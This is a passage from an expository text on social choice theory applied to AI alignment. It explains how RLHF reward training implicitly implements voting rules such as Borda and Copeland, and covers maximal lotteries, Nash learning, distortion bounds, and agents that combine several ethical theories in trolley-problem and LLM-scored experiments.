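Payments can make honesty worthwhile without changing the decision. Sun and colleagues use a version of a standard scheme in which each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others. Suppose three groups of patients hold the views in the clinic's first profile, with the credences as their weights, and a point is worth a fixed amount of money. Without the duty-based group, Tell would win, and the other two groups would get 4.0 points between them. With the duty-based group, Press wins and the other two get 3.7, so the duty-based group pays 0.3. Its weighted benefit is 0.35 × 8 = 2.8, so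 it keeps 2.5 after the payment. If it lies about Press to get Silent, its benefit rises to 3.5, but the others get 1.0, so it pays 3.0 and keeps 0.5.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding such payments made truthful reporting the best strategy in every case they tested. When the estimates of the groups' preferences are noisy, a group can gain a little by lying, but never more than twice its size multiplied by the largest error in those estimates.

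Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to know what model it would have trained without each group, which means ten extra training runs for ten groups. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training instead. This takes almost no extra computation, but it no longer guarantees honest reporting. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the provider may end up paying some of the groups.

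For moral questions, the bigger problem is the use of money. A theory can't pay. A rich patient would give up a given sum more easily than a poor one, so charging people in the same currency doesn't put their moral claims on a common scale.

Designers can also limit how much any one voter matters. A cap on scores limits how far a lie can move the total, though lying can still help the voter. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a limit based on quality for feedback from unvetted users. It shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should filter out careless clicking. But a user who disagrees with the designers about what makes an answer good may look the same as a careless one, and a patient manipulator could gain weight on easy questions and then use it on the ones they care about. Limits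 on each account also do little to stop an organised group from inflating its size by opening many accounts.

### Whether deals spoil honest voting

Proportional chances voting, the lottery in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, is a random dictatorship if the delegates make no deals. Each delegate should therefore vote for the act its theory ranks highest. But Newberry and Ord want the delegates to trade votes, which creates a new opportunity to misreport.

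In the first profile, the consequentialist and duty-based delegates both gain from replacing the original lottery with one between Tell and Press if the chance of Tell is between 25 and about 31 per cent. Suppose the duty-based delegates claim that Press is worth only 7.5 to them, when it is really worth 8. The highest chance of Tell that they seem able to accept falls to about 28 per cent. If they claim 7, it falls to 25 per cent, so the deal gives them all the gains from trade between the two groups. If they claim any less, no deal seems possible, and both groups keep the original lottery.

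Even if the final vote follows the deal faithfully, delegates can gain by bluffing in the negotiation before it. Better negotiation rules probably can't prevent this. If deals change the odds, the procedure as a whole is no longer a random dictatorship, and Gibbard's result suggests that delegates with some sets of preferences will gain by misreporting them. Newberry and Ord's pretend lottery is riskier still, because delegates who realized the lottery was pretend would know they were in an ordinary election and have the usual reasons to vote tactically.

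A ban on deals would keep the voting honest, but the delegates would lose what they could gain from deals. If the scores share a unit, a deal that gives Press a 72 per cent chance and Tell 28 per cent has an expected total of 5.8, compared with 4.8 for the lottery without deals. The deal would recover more than half of what the lottery loses, provided that the delegates' bluffing doesn't stop them from reaching it.

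## The voting rule hidden in preference training

Preference training has to turn conflicting human judgments into the behaviour of one language model. The standard method does this statistically, but it also works as a voting rule. This would matter even if every annotator reported honestly.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

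To predict choices from scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *z* depends only on the gap between the two scores, *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*):

P(*y* over *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Each recorded choice adds log(1 + e^−*g*) to the training loss, where *g* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss, which is equivalent to making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

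When developers adjust the language model, they subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the base model they started with. They maximise the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. If the language model could represent any set of probabilities, the best new probability of each answer would be proportional to

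(base probability of *y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/λ).

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO and RLHF give the same result in the idealised setting of *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025).

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose the clinic trains its assistant on patients' comparisons, and the patients hold the three rankings from the second profile. From best to worst, 40 per cent rank Tell, Press, Silent; 35 per cent rank Silent, Tell, Press; and 25 per cent rank Press, Silent, Tell. With many comparisons of every pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for Tell, 0 for Silent and −0.07 for Press.

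| Comparison | Share of patients who agree | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Tell over Press | 75% | 58% |
| Press over Silent | 65% | 48% |
| Silent over Tell | 60% | 43% |

The scores get two of the three majorities wrong, but they rank the acts exactly as the Borda rule does: Tell, Silent, Press. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that this always happens under ideal conditions. Let P(*y* over *z*) now stand for the actual share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in *r*(*y*) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) is zero. If every pair is equally common in the data, this means that

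Σ P(*y* over *z*) = Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)),

where both sums run over all the answers *z*, and comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the Borda score of *y*, apart from that constant half. The right side is the number of wins the scores predict, and it increases whenever *r*(*y*) does. An answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

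The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives other answers. Real training meets neither condition, so the theorem describes the result training aims for.

The drift penalty determines how much the scores affect the trained model's choices. If the base model is equally likely to choose each of the clinic's acts, a penalty weight λ of 1 leads the trained model to tell the partner 40 per cent of the time, stay silent 31 per cent and press the patient 29 per cent. With a λ of 0.05, it tells the partner more than 99 per cent of the time, even though telling scores only 0.27 higher than silence and 60 per cent of the patients prefer silence to telling.

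### Majority labels give another rule

Many developers collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's labels as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, under which the reward model ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote.

The choice between all the labels and majority labels can change which act gets the highest reward. Suppose 60 per cent of patients rank the acts Tell, Press, Silent, and the other 40 per cent rank them Press, Silent, Tell. With all the labels, Press averages 1.4 Borda points per patient and Tell 1.2, so the reward model gives the highest reward to Press, which nobody ranks last. With majority labels, Tell gets the highest reward because it wins both of its contests. In the second profile, each act wins one contest and loses one, so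 majority labels give all three the same reward, and the trained assistant keeps the base model's tendencies.

Either rule could be reasonable, and neither is clearly better. The Borda rule tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable, though critics say it rewards blandness. The Copeland rule follows majority preferences regardless of the size of the majority. A developer who discards minority labels to clean the data may not realise that doing so also chooses a voting rule.

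### Paraphrases as extra candidates

Because preference training follows the Borda rule, near-copies can change the result of training too. In the earlier example, adding a slightly worse copy of Silent made Silent win, but paraphrases that people like equally can instead help a different act.

Suppose the clinic's training data contain three wordings of Silent, and patients choose evenly between them. Each act's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, changes as follows:

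| Act | One wording of Silent | Three wordings of Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | 55% | 49% |
| Press | 47% | 54% |
| Silent (each wording) | 48% | 49% |

Press now gets the highest reward, even though the patients' views haven't changed, because it usually beats Silent and there are now three versions of Silent to beat.

Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to near-copies if an answer and its near-copy receive nearly the same reward, and adding the near-copy barely changes any other answer's reward. Standard training fails this test, but the weighted method described earlier passes it, provided that similar answers win at similar rates. An answer's weight is the share of randomly chosen points that lie nearer to it than to any other answer, in a space where similar answers are close together. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.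 If the three wordings of Silent split a third of the space equally, each gets a weight of one ninth, and Tell ranks first again.

The guarantee depends on how the developers measure similarity. "I will tell your partner" and "I will not tell your partner" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording could rate them as very similar, and the weighting would then treat opposite acts as near-copies.

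### Overruling everyone

Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity, as the Borda rule does, when each answer has its own separate score. But a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that unanimity can then fail for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add the results.

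The construction uses two features, which we can call firmness and clarity. Both are measured relative to answer C. Suppose 60 per cent of patients value both equally, while the other 40 per cent dislike firmness and don't care about clarity.

| Answer | Firmness | Clarity | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
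| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The larger group ranks A, B and C in that order, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse, so every comparison among the three splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores therefore put B halfway between A and C. B is also halfway between them in firmness, so the reward model can produce these scores by rewarding firmness and giving clarity a weight of zero. It then scores D below C because D is slightly less firm, even though every patient prefers D to C.

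Ge and colleagues add near-copies of A, B and C and train on every pair, so the training data includes the unanimous comparison. If the near-copies are close enough to the originals, the comparisons between them hardly affect the fit, and the reward model still gets the unanimous comparison wrong. The proof covers a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Majority labels don't help, because every linear rule that depends only on majorities can also violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues do construct a linear rule, based on the Copeland rule, that respects unanimity, but it chooses among rankings directly instead of minimising a loss.

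Making a reward model more flexible does not, on its own, guarantee that it will respect a unanimous preference, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a set of answers on which the best-fitting reward overrules a unanimous preference. The construction needs only two features and three voters, with 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of any width, if their parameters are suitably bounded.

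Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the total score difference that training can assign. When people disagree about a comparison, training penalizes a large gap between the scores, because it makes the minority's choices very improbable. Most of the limited score difference goes to comparisons that are common or that involve very different answers, so training can get a subtle comparison wrong even if everyone agrees about it.

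This suggests changing the data instead of the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under further assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimity if the training comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Even then, the reward model can fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking.

Many annotators will rarely agree unanimously, so the problem may matter more when the voters are a few written principles, which is the case Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind. If the principles cover helpfulness and toxicity, for example, an answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. The theorems show only that for each kind of reward model, there are data sets on which it makes this mistake. They don't show how often a large reward model makes it on ordinary data,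 and a larger model could fit any one of the constructed examples correctly.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

Even a reward model that can give every answer any score can't exactly match preferences that form a cycle. The gaps between its scores from Tell to Press, Press to Silent, and Silent back to Tell must add up to zero. But to match the patients' choices, the gaps would have to be 1.10, 0.62 and 0.41, which add up to about 2.12. This is why all three predictions in the earlier table are about 17 points too low.

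Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this problem depends on the reward model's representation, meaning the features it uses to tell answers apart. They split the difference between the reward model's loss and a perfect predictor's loss into a part that comes from treating different answers as the same and a part that comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit.

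The clinic's second profile shows both parts. If the representation separates all three acts, the excess loss averages 0.058 per comparison, all from the cycle. If the representation can't distinguish Tell from Press, only two options remain, so there is no cycle. The excess loss is then 0.065, all from the missing distinction.

Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on three sets of human preferences, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, the loss from missing distinctions fell and the loss from inconsistent preferences rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

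The split is exact, but a more detailed representation can't make the best possible reward model worse, because a model that can distinguish two answers can still give them the same score. The measured increases in error must therefore have another cause, such as imperfect fitting. It is safer to conclude that extra detail eventually stops helping, because the remaining error comes from disagreement between people.

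### Keeping the cycle

Another response is to replace the single best answer with a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other answer, or lottery over answers, beats it on average. In the second profile, Tell beats Press by 50 points, Press beats Silent by 30, and Silent beats Tell by 20. In a three-way cycle like this, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery gives Tell a 30 per cent chance, Press 20 per cent and Silent 50 per cent.

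We can check this by comparing the lottery with always choosing Tell. The lottery picks Press 20 per cent of the time, and Press loses to Tell by 50 points, which lowers the lottery's average margin by 10 points. It picks Silent 50 per cent of the time, and Silent beats Tell by 20 points, which raises the average by 10. The lottery therefore ties with Tell, and the same calculation shows that it ties with Press and Silent. The lottery picks Silent most often, whereas Borda-style training favours Tell.

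If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it, so on the clinic's first profile it picks Press. Exact copies of an answer share that answer's probability. Near-copies can still change the probabilities, however similar they are. If a small majority prefers a new wording of Silent to the old one, the new wording gets the whole 50 per cent and the old one gets nothing.

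Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, but they don't reduce its predictions to one score per answer. They then treat training as a game between two versions of the language model, in which each version tries to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. They look for a version that no opponent can beat on average:

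π* = the π that maximises min over π′ of P(π over π′).

Here π and π′ are two versions of the language model, and P(π over π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no drift penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. In practice, training approaches this solution by having the model compete against versions of itself, usually with a drift penalty for both sides.

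The earlier objection that lotteries can treat identical cases differently matters for decisions about disclosing an infection, but hardly for the tone of an answer.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Everything so far concerns which answers people prefer. If some people care much more than others, a rule that ignores strength of preference can choose an answer that does little good overall. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss. They suppose that each person gives each answer a value from 0 to 1, and that a person who values *y* at *u*(*y*) and *z* at *u*(*z*) chooses *y* with probability

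σ(η × (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))).

The number η (eta) sets how noisy people's choices are, and a higher η means less noise. When one answer is better by 0.2, a person picks it 55 per cent of the time if η is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if η is 10.

A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means people could get as little as a fifth of the possible benefit. This measure assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth as much as another's, so it needs the kind of common scale that was hard to find for moral theories.

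When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves this limit. For Borda-style training without a drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of that number. They also show that its worst case is at least about η when η is large, which is twice as bad as Nash learning.

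| η | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper limit for Borda-style training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof that no method can do better uses a population whose comparisons don't show which answer has the highest average value. Suppose η is 10 and there are many possible answers. About 4.8 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The first group nearly always chooses the special answer, while the rest choose against it only 52.5 per cent of the time. These effects cancel out, so every comparison in the data is an even split. But the special answer has an average value of 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other answer. Since the data look the same whichever answer is special, a training method can only pick at random, and it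 will probably pick the wrong one.

The factor of η/2 comes from the S-shaped curve that links values to choices. When two options differ little in value, each extra 0.01 of difference changes the probability of a choice by about η/4 × 0.01. When they differ by 1, the probability is already near its maximum, so each 0.01 has changed it by only about 0.005 on average. Weak preferences therefore influence the data up to η/2 times as much as they should. The proof for Nash learning uses this comparison once, because the Nash solution at least ties with the best possible model. The proof for Borda-style training uses it twice, which is why the limit for that method is squared.

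More reliable choices make the problem worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. If people with weak preferences often choose at random, their choices partly cancel out, and strong preferences have more influence on the result.

The drift penalty can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, one of which people value highly and compare very often but the base model almost never produces. Fitting these frequent comparisons causes training to rank the other two answers in the wrong order. The penalty then keeps the model from producing the highly valued answer, so it has to choose between the two misranked ones. The distortion from standard training can grow exponentially with η in such cases, while the distortion from Nash learning stays within about η/2, measured against the best model that stays equally close to the base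 model. The example relies on a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be without that mismatch.

The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. In the worst case, the top model could be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how far the actual ranking is from the ideal one.

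### What a second comparison reveals

One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from a deeply divided one. If patients split evenly between Tell and Silent, they may all have no real preference, or half may strongly want Tell and the other half Silent. A compromise such as Press might be pointless in the first case but valuable in the second.

A second comparison from the same person can help, because it shows which preferences go together. In the example with the special answer, suppose each person compares one answer with two others. An ordinary answer wins both comparisons 25 per cent of the time, as it would if the results were coin tosses. The special answer wins both about 26.2 per cent of the time, because the people who love it choose it twice. With enough data, a method could use this small difference to identify the special answer. (This assumes that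 a person's random errors are independent between comparisons.)

Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences relate to the features of answers, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. Developers could then train for average welfare, fairness to the worst-off, or some other goal. Asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to choose, can also provide more information than pairwise comparisons alone.

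But the extra information helps only if the training method uses it. Borda-style training and Nash learning count only how often each answer beats each other answer, so they discard which choices came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower limit on distortion applies to both methods, however many comparisons each person makes.

### Who bears the loss

An average can also hide large losses for particular people. Wojtowicz and colleagues make these losses easier to calculate by describing a model by its impact instead of its parameters. A model's impact is a list of numbers, one for each feature of its answers. Each number measures how far the model's choices favour that feature, compared with picking between two answers at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature.

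The earlier comparison between RLHF and a random dictatorship also holds when people choose noisily. Under the same assumptions about features and training questions, RLHF has the same impact as answering each question by copying a randomly chosen annotator. This follows from the balance condition behind the Borda result, which requires predicted wins to match actual wins overall but not in each comparison, as the clinic's table of predictions shows.

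Because welfare is a simple sum in this framework, designers can set a floor on each person's welfare and then maximise the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than they would if the model chose at random.

A test of the framework used 2,387 annotators' comparisons of chatbot answers. Maximising total welfare, RLHF and the strategyproof lottery each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's preferences conflicted with everyone else's. These results come from real choices, but the models were simple formulas with 15 features, and no one trained a language model to test the results.

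Another way to protect people is to give different groups different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. Their method keeps a separate lottery for each group and mixes the lotteries for users who belong to several. Each new comparison from a user updates the lotteries of all that user's groups. With enough data, the method reaches the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once, and it can do much better for a group whose members share a favourite.

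Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They then measured distortion in whichever of six groups fared worst:

| Method | Distortion in the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Separate lotteries for groups | 1.08 |
| Random coffee, no training | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Ordinary Nash learning raised average welfare but left the worst-off group with less than a random coffee would have given them. So even a method with the best possible guarantee for the population as a whole can fail a minority. But all the distortions were small, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than training a language model.

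Separate lotteries work when each person can receive a different answer. The clinic's assistant could adapt its tone to each patient this way, but it can't both keep the patient's secret and reveal it to the partner.

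## Agents scored by several ethical theories

Preference training combines the moral views behind annotators' choices into one reward without identifying any ethical theory. Some researchers instead give an AI system several theories, score the available acts under each one, and combine the scores with a rule that anyone can inspect. This makes it easier to see where the scores come from, what happens to a theory that the others outweigh, and whether the system's tests could have exposed a bad rule.

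### Theories that bid for control

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built what they describe as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Instead of the usual single reward function, the agents have one for each ethical theory. The function for theory *i*, *W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), gives the choiceworthiness under that theory of taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s*′. The designers also give each theory a credence *C*ᵢ.

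An action that looks harmless can have terrible consequences later, so the agent also needs to know what each action leads to. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the expected total choiceworthiness, according to theory *i*, of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the agent's usual behaviour, which is a compromise between all the theories.

In the first of their two methods, Nash voting, each theory has its own small neural network and a budget of votes. At every step, each network votes some amount for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total

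Σ *C*ᵢ × *V*ᵢ(*s*, *a*),

where *V*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is theory *i*'s vote. The sizes of a network's votes come out of its budget, and a network that spends everything early has no say later. Training teaches each network to vote in whatever way earns most for its own theory. (The method has little in common with Nash's bargaining solution or Nash learning. Its name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no voter could do better by changing only its own votes.)

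Lehman and Ecoffet's slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* give an example with two theories. One has 0.2 credence and a budget of 3.5 points, and it votes +1 for doing nothing and −2 for pulling a switch. The other has 0.8 credence and votes −0.5 and +1. Weighted by credence, doing nothing gets 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 and pulling the switch gets −0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent pulls the switch. The first theory has used 3 points of its budget and has 0.5 left.

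Here credence multiplies each theory's votes rather than its budget, which matters if larger votes use disproportionately more of the budget. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. If each theory's budget equaled its credence, utilitarianism with credence 0.6 could cast a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and beat deontology, which with credence 0.4 could cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63. But if someone divided deontology into two versions with credence 0.2 each, the two together could cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 and win. Multiplying the votes by credence prevents such a split from changing the result.

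The second method, variance voting, doesn't let the theories choose their votes. The agent calculates them from each theory's *Q* values and takes the action with the highest

Σ *C*ᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*)) / σᵢ.

Here μᵢ(*s*) is the average of theory *i*'s values for the actions available in situation *s*, and σᵢ² is the variance of those values, averaged over all the situations the agent encounters. This extends the variance normalisation that philosophers proposed for single choices to sequences of choices. Ecoffet and Lehman show that, under simplifying assumptions, Nash voting becomes variance voting if each network must vote in proportion to its theory's real preferences and can vary only the overall size of its votes.

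The agent learns the *Q* values with a method called SARSA, so the whole system is Variance-SARSA. After each step, it moves *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) towards

*W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ × *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′),

where γ is a discount on the future and *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The more common method, Q-learning, would use the action theory *i* likes best. Ecoffet and Lehman show what goes wrong with that in a case where the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others. With Q-learning, utilitarianism's vote for lying is too strong because it assumes that the push will follow. The agent lies, deontology then outvotes utilitarianism on the push, and the result is a lie that saves nobody.

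### What the trolley tests exposed

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a trolley will hit X people (X varies from 1 to 10) unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0, because only harm the agent causes counts.

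Under Nash voting, the agent took the action favoured by the theory with more credence, whatever the value of X. Each network used its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so a utilitarian network cast as many votes to save one extra life as to save nine. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row on a single budget, saving votes became useful, and the stakes began to matter.

Variance voting responded to the stakes in both cases. In a one-step version of the problem, its formula favours diverting the trolley when X is 2 only if utilitarianism has more than about 84 per cent of the credence, but about 37 per cent is enough when X is 10. The threshold changes with X because σ is an average over all values of X. If each problem were normalised separately, the theory with more credence would always determine the choice, as in the two-act choices described earlier.

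A second test added a compromise:

| Theory | Push a man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is not the best act under either theory, but it is much better than the worst act under both. Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor glitches. Variance voting chose it whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. With equal credences and X at 10, the one-step totals are 0.71 for diverting, 0.04 for pushing and −0.75 for doing nothing. Nash voting did occasionally choose diverting when its networks trained without knowing which theory they would face. This suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem, since a network that can predict its rival exactly can reliably win by voting at full strength.

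Variance voting failed the last test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simplest problem, scoring it −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The action is never the best choice under either theory, but it raises utilitarianism's σ far more than deontology's. In the one-step version with X at 10, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from about 37 to 78 per cent under variance voting, while Nash voting is unaffected.

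So the clinic's problem with Publish also appears in a trained agent. A designer could delete any act that is worst under every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman note that this fails once a third theory with a tiny credence favours doomsday. They link the trade-off between their voting methods to Arrow's theorem. Variance voting satisfies unanimity but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. They suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting satisfies independence but violates unanimity.

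They also give a reason to avoid lotteries that doesn't appear when the agent makes only one choice. Suppose the agent has 0.001 credence in a theory that recommends shutting down the internet forever. If the agent picks a theory at random at every step, weighted by credence, it has about a 63 per cent chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps.

The experiments were small, with two theories, scores written by hand and one training run per variant. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman picked the plot that seemed most representative. A deeper problem with variance voting is that σ depends on the situations the agent meets, and those depend on what it does. They construct a case where going left raises the influence of the theory that prefers right, and going right does the opposite, so training never settles. So the exchange rate between theories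 depends partly on the agent's own behavior, and it can also shift when designers update the credences. A shifting rate is dangerous for the reason given in Gustafsson's argument about sequences.

Even so, these were suitable tests of an aggregation rule. The researchers knew every theory's scores, so they could say in advance which pattern of choices would count as a failure.

### A language model as the source of scores

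Writing every score by hand isn't practical outside a grid world. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, get the scores from a language model. Their system, AMULED, starts with an agent that has already learned an ordinary task. At each step, a program describes the situation to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asks it to divide a total belief of 1 among the available actions. It does this once for each of five ethical standpoints: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. The program then combines the five sets of beliefs, and the combined belief in an action becomes the agent's reward for taking it. A penalty for drifting from the original behaviour keeps the agent performing its original task.

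The standpoints share a common scale because each one's beliefs are made to sum to 1. This resembles Leicht's proposal to give every theory the same number of points, except that the numbers here measure confidence. If one action is certainly but only slightly better from a standpoint, it would get nearly all of that standpoint's belief. An action that is probably much better might get only 0.6. The fused reward therefore doesn't reflect whether a firm view concerns something trivial or a life.

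The language model also does some of the aggregation internally, where nobody can inspect it. The consequentialist prompt covers both utilitarianism and ethical egoism, the view that agents should serve their own interests, so the model has to merge the two theories into one set of beliefs.

In the first task, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk, with five crying babies and six sleeping babies in the way. Entering a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and entering a sleeping baby's square wakes it. The robot should take a short path, comfort as many babies as it can and wake none. AMULED learned the ethical part almost perfectly and beat an agent trained on simulated human feedback from a program that followed ethical rules. A simple hand-written reward, +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one, did better than both. AMULED didn't always find the ideal path,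 because the language model sometimes moved onto a sleeping baby's square just after outputting a decision to avoid it, even when another move would have brought the robot just as close to the milk.

The second task is a driving game with five lanes and 300 time steps. The car should avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and rescue elderly women trapped in traffic by driving close to them. The hand-written reward worked badly here. It gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane, and the agent trained on it pursued rescues but collided and changed lanes often. AMULED rescued fewer women than that agent but more than the agent trained on simulated human feedback, and it kept more of its original driving skill. AMULED still crashed more often than the agent with no ethical training.

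Dubey and colleagues also trained agents on one standpoint at a time. In the driving game, the consequentialist agent rescued the fewest people because it tended to stay in its lane. This is strange because consequentialism aims for the best outcomes, and it suggests that the scores depend heavily on how the language model interprets a short prompt.

Dubey and colleagues compared AMULED's fusion rule with three simpler ones: the mean, the maximum (the highest belief any standpoint has in an action), and a majority vote, which gives a reward of 1 to the action that most standpoints rank first. They ran each trained agent 50 times. AMULED's rule mostly did best on the ethical goals, except for lane changes. The maximum came closest to it in the milk task, and the majority vote came closest on rescues.

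The comparison mixes two things, however. AMULED's rule exaggerates whatever lead an action has, as the arithmetic below shows, so it pushes the agent harder than the mean does against the same penalty for drifting. Part of its advantage over the mean may come from that stronger push. (This can't explain its lead over the majority vote, which pushes harder still.)

Dubey and colleagues recommend their system only for routine, low-stakes uses such as kitchen robots. They accept that five separate standpoints oversimplify how people reason, that the language model's beliefs may be biased, and that fusion can make ethical tensions harder to see. They have not yet asked people whether they agree with the agents' choices.

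### Are theories like sensors?

AMULED's fusion rule comes from engineering, where programs combine readings from several sensors to find a fault in a machine. The final step is Dempster's rule, from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. When every source divides its belief among single options, as in AMULED, the rule multiplies the sources' beliefs in each option and rescales the products to sum to 1:

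*m*(*a*) = *m*₁(*a*) × *m*₂(*a*) / Σ *m*₁(*b*) × *m*₂(*b*),

where the sum runs over all the options *b*.

This makes sense for sensors. If two sensors are each 90 per cent sure that a pump has failed, and their errors are independent, the odds that it has failed are 81 to 1, so an engineer should be about 99 per cent sure. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes the many-source version of the rule as a rule for independent and equally reliable evidence.

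AMULED's standpoints don't meet that description. One language model produces all five sets of beliefs, so if it misjudges how far away a car is, it will probably make the same mistake in all five. The more fundamental problem is that both sensors measure whether the pump has failed, while a duty-based theory and consequentialism judge an act by different standards. The two theories can disagree about an act without either being mistaken. Dempster's rule therefore fits the earlier case of 100 doctors reading a scan, but not the case of 100 patients who want different things.

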